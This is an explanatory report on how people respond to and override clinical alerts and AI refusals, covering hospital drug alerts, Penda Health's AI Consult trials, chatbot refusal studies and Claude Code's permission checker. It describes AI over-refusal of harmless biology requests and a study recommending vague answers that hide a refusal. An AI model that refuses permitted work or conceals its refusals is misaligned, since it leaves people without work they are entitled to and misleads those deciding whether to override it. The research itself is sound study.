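Patients whose doctors override alerts inappropriately may already be sicker. The Boston study of the commercial software adjusted for a general score of organ failure, which can't capture everything that makes a particular drug risky. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 extra days in intensive care. The harm could have caused the longer stays, but patients who stay longer also have more time to be harmed, and researchers looked for events until the drug order ended.

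Patients' heart readings before treatment could explain a good part of the link between inappropriate overrides and harm. Most of the interaction alerts in the study warned about drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measure from a heart tracing that signals a risk of cardiac arrest when it is too long. Reviewers considered the patient's QTc before treatment when they judged an override, and then counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event. A patient who starts near 500 is more likely to have an override judged inappropriate, and also more likely to exceed 500 whatever the doctor prescribes. At least 36 of the 56 events were QTc prolongation.

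The study's one life-threatening event shows how hard it is to assign a cause. The patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already above the threshold. A doctor overrode an alert and added trazodone, an antidepressant, to the patient's existing ritonavir, an antiviral. The patient, who was also receiving quetiapine for agitation, then had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed this as a potential event, meaning that something other than the drugs could have caused it. They classed 52 of the 56 events as potential and four as definite.

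The team reduced the risk of hindsight bias by setting its criteria in advance and keeping its verdicts on the overrides from the people judging harm. Selective sampling is a bigger concern. The researchers chose alerts partly for their frequency and severity, and the overrides they reviewed were only about a tenth of all alerts of the five types. They also left out patients who went home within a day. The results therefore describe some of the riskier alerts in some of the sickest patients, and other hospitals shouldn't expect the same rate of harm.

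The larger problem is the lack of a comparison with doctors who followed the same alerts. Comparing bad overrides with good ones can show that reviewers can spot dangerous prescriptions, but not how many injuries the doctors would have prevented by complying, since the alternative drug may carry its own risks.

Studies that measure what happens after alerts are introduced come closer to answering this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 such studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Two of the seven were randomised trials; one found shorter stays in intensive care, and the other found a lower risk of injury. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found low-strength evidence that prescribing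 software prevents adverse drug events, but moderate-strength evidence that improved or targeted versions do.

Some inappropriate overrides almost certainly cause injuries, but heeding a typical alert prevents very little harm. AHRQ PSNet's *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* summarises an analysis of outpatient prescriptions that found it took more than 300 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event.

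### The national cost estimate

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, tried to put a price on inappropriate overrides in American hospitals. They started with 40,990 inpatients at Brigham and Women's and scaled up the drug orders to the 29.7 million adults discharged from US hospitals in 2014. Rates from the medical literature supplied the rest. Their basic model gives:

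- 78.8 million alerts
- 5.5 million inappropriate overrides
- about 196,600 adverse drug events
- $871 million to $1.8 billion in treatment costs

These totals imply that doctors wrongly overrode 7% of alerts and that 3.6 of every 100 wrong overrides led to an event. The estimate assumes that those events were preventable and that patients elsewhere receive drug orders much as Brigham's do. The second assumption is weak, because even Brigham's own number of alerts rose about fivefold when it changed its software in 2015. The estimate also excludes lawsuits and the costs of injury to the patients themselves, so the true cost could be higher.

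In the same model, staff spent 175,000 hours answering alerts, or about eight seconds per alert, worth $16.9 million. On these figures, harm costs at least 50 times as much as the interruptions. The comparison leaves out alert fatigue, which could make the burden of each extra alert much greater than eight seconds of staff time, so it may not justify adding more alerts.

### Reviewing overrides of an AI agent's refusals

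A hospital could review overrides of an AI agent's refusals in the same way, and the agent's log might help by recording what information the agent had and why it refused. The reviewers should set their criteria before they see any outcomes, and they shouldn't work for the company that sells the agent. They should also check whether the doctor did any monitoring they promised, since a promise alone was little assurance in Boston primary care.

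The harm rates are much harder to apply to overrides of AI refusals. In Boston, pharmacists and nurses checked doctors' orders, and most of the inappropriate high-dose orders never reached the patient. Those checks remain when a doctor types in a prescription that an agent refused to draft, but there may be none when a user talks an agent into acting directly, so the same bad decision could do more harm.

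## Field studies of a language model that warns clinicians

Drug alerts come from fixed rules, which is one reason so many of them are wrong for the patient. A language model can read the whole record, including free-text notes, before it raises a warning, so its alerts might be more accurate. The best evidence on how clinicians respond to such warnings comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there are treated by clinical officers, who train for three years, spend another year as supervised interns, and often have no senior colleague to ask. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

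### How AI Consult warns a clinician

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It works like this:

1. The clinician types notes into the patient's electronic record. Each time the clinician leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far to the model, without the patient's name.
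2. The model returns a colour, a rationale and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up.
4. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the record exactly as it was.
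5. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

A red alert is therefore a soft stop that asks for no override reason.

Yellow alerts can also change a patient's care. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and came with a recommendation to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect.

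### Advice on request in 2024

The first version had no colours and did nothing until the clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* lists four prompts the clinician could choose from. The longest prompt returned several paragraphs of feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the longest prompt.

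In 917 of the visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in the notes in response to the advice. Many of these notes contained no safety problem to fix, so most of the 917 visits were not inappropriate overrides. A closer count of inappropriate overrides is the 362 visits (25%) in which the notes contained a potentially harmful plan, the model gave helpful advice and the clinician went ahead with the plan anyway.

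Clinicians also followed bad advice. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final record, 25 in full and 42 in part. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but the two percentages measure different things. If the conclusion were right, pressing clinicians to comply could do more harm than good. The 22% appears to come from about 540 visits in which the first draft of the notes contained a danger, which the advice reduced in 118. The 58% counts harmful advice that appeared in the final notes, even if the clinician had written the same thing before receiving it. That probably happened in some cases, since an audit of the cases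 flagged as major found mostly omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

The notes also can't show what a clinician planned to do but had not yet written. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this at two clinics in Nigeria by having health workers write a care plan for each patient before they saw the model's feedback. The workers could then revise the plan. Doctors at the clinics assessed both versions without knowing which was which.

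Penda's clinicians may have ignored good advice partly because they had also seen advice that didn't fit their clinics. The model sometimes recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In one case it expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Clinicians told interviewers that such responses made them lose confidence in the tool.

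### Setting the threshold in the prompt

The 2025 version runs on every visit, so Penda had to decide what was serious enough to interrupt a clinician. Penda sets this threshold in AI Consult's prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with each record. The prompt defines red, yellow and green for each part of the visit and gives examples of each. To make the model stricter or more lenient, Penda rewrites a definition or adds an example.

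Korom and colleagues describe Penda both tightening and relaxing the standard for a red alert. Penda added examples to make sure missing vital signs triggered a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early prompts also produced red alerts when the patient's history was incomplete. Those alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to write far longer notes, so Penda relaxed the standard. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

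Some of the excess alerts came from the software around the model. In testing, the software treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, which triggered another check of a half-written note and often another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing the trigger. A team that looked only at the number of alerts might have loosened the prompt instead and lost good warnings.

Penda also built a hidden mode, in which the model checks the record and the software logs the response without showing it to the clinician. Penda used this mode to find out which alerts would have gone to clinicians who did not have the tool. A deployer could use the same method to count the alerts from a new prompt before showing any to clinicians.

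A threshold written in words is easy to change but harder to audit. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model, but a new model may apply the same wording more or less strictly. To work out why an alert was red, an investigator would need the prompt, the model version and the record as it stood when the alert appeared.

### Visits left in red

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it in hidden mode for the rest. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their tables add up to 39,579, apparently because someone transposed two digits. The group with the tool has 20,589 visits in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

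Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was red. Penda also calculated this rate in the hidden mode, where clinicians saw no alerts. The hospital drug-alert logs lack this comparison.

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, at the end | 20% | 40% |
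| First response red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| First response red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

For the first month, showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. The software was slow, and the pop-ups did not appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. According to OpenAI, clinicians also often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

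Penda sped up the software, reviewed a number of red alerts and found them generally of high quality. In March it began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others every week, and managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into, and many were surprised by their ranking. By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had halved among clinicians who could see the alerts.

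Nobody can say how much of this was due to the peer comparison, because Penda introduced it alongside the coaching and soon after the technical fixes. The comparison also seems to have worked least well on the clinicians who most needed it. The rate for the clinician at the 10th percentile fell from 20% to zero, while the rate at the 90th percentile rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the clinicians with the highest rates had disengaged altogether. A hospital that relied on peer comparison would still need another way to deal with such clinicians.

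#### Left in red and the override rate

The left-in-red rate is much lower than the override rates for drug alerts partly because it is a share of all visits, including those with no red alert. Dividing it by the share of visits that started red gives an override rate, though a rough one, because some visits turn red only after the first check. By this estimate, clinicians who could see the alerts left about 80 to 90% of red visits unresolved at the start of the study and 57% at the end. The average override rate for drug interaction alerts was about 80% in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues.

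Another problem with counting resolved alerts as heeded is that some alerts resolve even when clinicians can't see them. By the same arithmetic, 10 to 20% of the visits that started red in the hidden group, where clinicians saw no warnings, did not end red. Presumably the clinicians had simply finished filling in the record. Without a hidden group, a reader of the log would attribute those changes to the alerts.

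A clinician can also be right to leave a visit in red. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. That override was justified, but it would have counted against the clinician in the peer comparison.

In a study by Korom and colleagues, 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the doctors found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the model returned for that part of the visit.

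| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about treatment errors, but the doctors found no such error in about a third of the visits left in red. A clinician trying to leave no visits in red would therefore change some sound plans. The colours were no guide to errors in testing. The doctors' verdicts were also unreliable, since they agreed only weakly on whether an error was present (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29).

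A clinician can also turn a red alert green by changing the notes without changing the care. Notes grew longer among clinicians with the tool. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors who rated them found 13%. Korom and colleagues concede that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

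The doctors who rated the visits still found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who could see the alerts in the main period, after the first month. The reductions in the first month were only 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that alerts help only when people act on them. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that an unusually high baseline error rate and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, so they must have counted many things as errors that would never hurt anyone.

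### Two deaths during the rollout

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, two of which concerned deaths. The evidence doesn't support describing either death as a case in which a clinician ignored a correct warning.

The first patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The model returned several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The clinician was in the group without access, so the alerts stayed hidden and nobody overrode them.

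The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The clinician was in the group with access to the model, which returned several red alerts recommending reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when the pop-ups did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues say it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

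The review concluded that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths. This conclusion concerns the value of the warnings and does not establish what the second clinician knew. An investigator must show that a warning reached someone before holding them accountable for overriding it. Penda later began recording acknowledgements, which at least show that a clinician closed the pop-up.

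The first death instead raises a question about the deployer, because Penda's log contained a correct warning before the patient died, but the study's design hid it from the clinician. Testing the tool on half the staff was reasonable, since without the test, perhaps none of them would have had it. But an organisation that runs a model in hidden mode could send the most urgent alerts to a supervisor. This might save a life, though it would slightly weaken the comparison.

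### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether the warnings help patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or other safety event.

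Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant. The adjustment reverses the raw result, which is possible because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reports is the decrease in the adjusted odds.

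The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. It had enough patients to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began in the same network four days after the rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult the week before. The falling share of visits that started red suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid red alerts, and if so, these clinicians would have brought that knowledge into the trial.

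#### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

Agweyu and colleagues published a flow diagram that gives the counts behind the percentages. The 71.6% figure does not show that clinicians rejected sound advice that often.

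| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** |
| **Decisions judged unjustified** | **15** | **487** | **214** |

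Clinicians rejected sound advice outright in 206 of 918 cases (22%), and the panel judged at most 18 of those rejections justified. In most of the decisions it judged "unjustified", clinicians had followed part of the advice. A red alert often contains several recommendations. In one example published by OpenAI, the model recommended reconsidering the diagnosis of a patient with anaemia, looking for the cause, considering further tests and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. A clinician who did two of the four would have improved the patient's care, but the panel might still have judged the decision "unjustified".

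The panel seems to have applied a strict standard. It judged 180 of the fully compliant decisions justified, the same as the number of times clinicians followed sound advice in full, and it rarely accepted a reason for less than full compliance. The reviewers knew what the model had recommended, which may have made departures from it look worse, and AI Consult had given clinicians no field for explaining their decisions. In Boston primary care, reviewers who searched the notes found a possible reason for most of the overrides that clinicians had left unexplained.

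If partial compliance does not count as an override, clinicians overrode 23.2% of these alerts, and 214 of the 232 overrides were inappropriate. That is almost the reverse of what Park and colleagues found in Seoul, as one would expect when most alerts are correct.

The 91.8% is not quite a positive predictive value, though, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong. A clinician who skips an unnecessary suggestion does little damage, which may help explain why the treatment failure rate was about 2% despite so many "unjustified" decisions.

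The trial is also more reassuring about harmful advice than the 2024 review. Clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 recommendations that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (60%), compared with 712 of the 918 sound ones (78%). They were somewhat more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, though 42 is a small number. A policy that pushed clinicians to follow every red alert would probably increase both percentages.

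### When clinicians stop using the tool

A correct warning can fail without being overridden if clinicians stop using the tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early test of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The hospital introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four-week pilot. As use declines, a tool's override rate can stay low or even fall while the number of missed warnings rises, so a hospital should report how often staff use the tool as well as how often they override it.

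Use of the first AI Consult rose over the three months it was studied, but clinicians still asked for advice in only 47% of consultations. Penda solved this by making the checks automatic, which also made the log more complete because it now includes visits in which a clinician would not have thought to ask.

### If the same model could refuse

AI Consult never refuses anything, because clinicians write all the orders themselves. Korom and colleagues expect that later tools may include agents that carry out actions in the medical record once a clinician confirms them. If such an agent refused every order that AI Consult now marks red, most of its refusals would probably be sound, and clinicians might be right to override far fewer of them than they do ordinary drug alerts.

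Partial compliance would work differently after a refusal, however. A clinician can accept half the advice in a red alert and move on, but a clinician whose request was refused would have to revise it until the agent accepted it. The agent would have no information beyond what the clinician had typed. The easiest revision might be to add a line to the notes, such as a symptom that justifies the drug, and the patient could then receive the same treatment that the agent had first refused to order.

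## How people respond when a general-purpose AI declines

AI Consult only gives warnings. Research on refusals is mostly about chatbots, and most of it measures how people feel about a refusal rather than what they do next.

### Wrong answers rated above refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and watch an AI system appear to type a response to each. The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, making some correct, some plausible but wrong, and some refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

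| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

The published figures imply that participants' satisfaction, on a five-point scale, averaged about 3.7 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong answers and 1.4 for refusals. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a separate five-point scale.

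Participants must have found many of the wrong answers believable, because they rated them about 3.1 for accuracy on average, just above the middle of the scale. The result therefore doesn't mean that people prefer answers they know to be false. Participants also lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, whereas a doctor faces the consequences of a wrong prescription. The preference still matters because developers use people's ratings to train their models, and Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings like these could learn to guess when it ought to decline.

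An explanation raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points. When refusals were frequent, the gain was only 0.18 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Each explanation was a short stock statement that the system had found either too little information or conflicting information. People in the frequent group saw each statement twice, so they may have tired of the wording rather than of the refusals. A specific explanation, such as the name of a drug interaction, might work better when refusals are frequent.

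Even rare, explained refusals slightly lowered average satisfaction. Across all 18 responses, it was 3.21 in the group that received them and 3.38 in the group with no refusals (p = 0.049). The refusals account for almost all of the difference.

Participants did not trust the system's answers more when it sometimes declined to give one. They judged its answers about equally accurate in all five groups (p = 0.79), and their overall opinion of the system hardly varied (p = 0.70). The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

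All these refusals were for lack of information. People might react differently to an agent that declines because an action is dangerous.

### Reactions to different styles of refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested refusals based on safety. They gave 480 people ordinary questions and asked them to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious motive. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and the motive was either to help a relative or to expose someone else's private conversations. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales. The averages below are the score for a full answer plus the published differences.

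| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Vague answer | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend answering vaguely, which they call "partial compliance". The AI appears to cooperate but leaves out the useful details without saying so. Participants rated this slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason, presumably because they did not notice anything was missing.

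It would be bad for an agent to conceal a refusal, because a doctor who doesn't know that the agent has declined can't decide whether to override it. Some users dislike concealment too. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* called soft refusals "camouflage" and preferred blunt ones because they were easy to recognise.

People seem to give a correct refusal some credit, at least when they can recognise it as a refusal, though they still dislike it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, adding up the coefficients for each situation puts satisfaction with a bare refusal about 0.7 points higher when people's imagined motive was malicious, and satisfaction with an explained refusal about 0.6 points higher. With vague answers there was no difference. These figures contradict the paper's own conclusion that people reacted worse to a refusal when the motive was malicious, which would mean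 that correct refusals annoy people more than mistaken ones.

Two other studies are consistent with these findings. Nahar and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) in which about 105 people found brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that, in this analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. But voters could often see another model's answer beside the refusal, which a user of a single agent can't.

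Ratings taken straight after a refusal may also understate its value. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals, who rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 out of 7 and the short-term effects at 3.49. They were judging written scenarios, so these ratings are predictions. But one user recalled being angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and later thinking it had been right.

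Many current models soften a refusal by offering something else. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models offered an alternative or a change of topic in 55% of cases, and had already carried out an alternative in 39%. For an agent that writes prescriptions, offering an alternative is safer than drafting one without being asked, because a hurried doctor might sign the draft.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

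The rate of mistaken refusal depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Rates in biology have been much higher. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless biology prompts to two earlier Claude models, five times each. Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise rate across biology, but a researcher with similar questions would have had good reason to override most of Opus 4.7's refusals.

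Other developers' models refused far less. Across the benchmark's full set, which also includes prompts it doesn't class as benign, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never did. Refusing less doesn't make them better at judging requests, since a model that avoids mistaken refusals by never refusing also makes no correct ones.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. In tests by another company, Artificial Analysis, it passed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions. But Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no such handover.

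These figures are compatible, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking. A developer can report a low rate across all users while one group of professionals is refused repeatedly. Anthropic says the safeguards on a later version, Fable 5.1, block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A hospital or laboratory should test an agent on its own staff's requests before relying on these figures.

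### What chatbot users do next

Kireyev provides the best evidence on behaviour, using two large public collections of chatbot conversations. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers.

In seven of the 13 comparisons precise enough to be useful, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drop for the January 2024 version was 9.8 points. These are old models, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing them, so today's figures could be quite different.

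Comparing users who were refused with users who were answered can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusal on whether people continue, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but adjusting for the prompt reduced the difference to 3 points, which could have been due to chance.

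Some users keep pressing a request after the AI declines it. Among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. But this group was unusually determined, and Kireyev does not treat it as typical.

The logs can't show what the users who stopped did next. They may have accepted the refusal, done the task themselves or asked another chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, one user went to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and found that it could at least offer some guidance. ChatGPT's log would look the same if that user had given up.

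### Approving an agent's actions

Data on agents come mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Approval rates do not measure how often users override the agent, because it asks permission for routine commands as well as risky ones, and asking does not mean that it objects. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But plans come up less often than commands, and a user may reject one because of its design rather than any danger.

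Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly harmful command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks much like alert fatigue. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

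The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for the automatic checker. The 910 people who approved the command didn't override a correct refusal, because they had received no warning that it was dangerous. The experiment shows that asking for approval is a weak safeguard, but not how people would respond to an agent that declined and explained why.

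A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands. A person who does this has in effect approved every later action in advance, and the log contains no individual decision to review.

A block by the automatic checker is closer to a true refusal. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the checker would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct.

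In automatic mode, users cannot override the checker's block on some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants the action has to leave that mode or run the command personally. Anthropic does not say how often people do either.

### The missing override rate

No developer or researcher appears to have published figures on how often people override AI agents' refusals. Agent benchmarks can't measure this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the benchmarks fix the user's role in advance and test only what the model does.

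The override rate should be the number of refusals that people overrode divided by the number of separate actions that an agent declined and a person knew about. Blocks that the agent resolved by itself should be left out, and five attempts at the same action should count as one refusal. A refusal should count as overridden if the person then had the action done unchanged, by any route, within a set time. If the user supplies a missing fact and the agent then agrees, the user has corrected the refusal rather than overridden it.

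The numerator is the hard part. Suppose an agent declines 1,000 actions, with these invented results:

| What the person does | Cases | Override? | Visible in the agent's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent to go ahead | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Does the task by hand | 150 | Yes | No |
| Uses another tool | 100 | Yes | No |
| Accepts a safer version | 250 | No | Yes |
| Drops the task | 300 | No | No |

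The true override rate is 45%, but the log shows only 20%. In 550 cases the log ends at the refusal, with no way to tell the 250 hidden overrides from the 300 cases where people gave up. If the agent was wrong to refuse and its users went elsewhere, the developer would see a refusal that people seemed to accept.

An employer could find some of the hidden cases by searching its own records for the refused action, as Park and colleagues did for repeat prescriptions. The search would miss anyone who used a personal account with another company's chatbot and kept the result outside the employer's systems. To find those cases, the employer would have to ask its staff, who might not want to admit what they had done.

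People who switch tools permanently also distort later figures. If they were the users most inclined to override refusals, the first agent's override rate would fall after they left, even if its refusals had not improved.

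## Trials of required reasons and hard stops

A deployer that wants people to heed its system can make the system harder to override. Hospitals have tried several levels of difficulty, and the table shows how each would apply to the doctor who prescribed co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin.

| Level | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing; a line of text appears beside the order |
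| Required click | Close a box |
| Required reason | Pick a reason, such as "will monitor", from a list |
| Visible reason | Type a reason that colleagues can read in the patient's record |
| Near-absolute block | Phone a pharmacist, or state a permitted purpose |

That doctor faced a required reason and got past it with one click.

### Notices and clicks

Alerts that require a response (interruptive alerts) seem to work better than notices the prescriber can ignore (passive alerts), but the evidence is limited. In one simulation, prescribers made fewer errors with either type than with no alert, and their error rate with passive alerts was about 3.6 times their rate with interruptive ones. Two randomised trials of passive reminders to order laboratory tests found no significant improvement over no reminder. All four studies of passive alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing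 and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial, and non-randomised studies tend to give more favourable results. Among studies of interruptive alerts in the same review, 38 of 43 non-randomised studies found a benefit, compared with 8 of 12 randomised trials.

On hospital wards, requiring clinicians to respond to an alert may add nothing. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,963 clinicians who might order warfarin together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a combination that can cause bleeding. Half got the ordering software's standard passive alert, and half got a custom alert they had to answer. Over 16 months, clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts they had to answer and 28% of the passive ones. The adjusted odds of inappropriate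 ordering were 1.22 times as high with the required response (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely.

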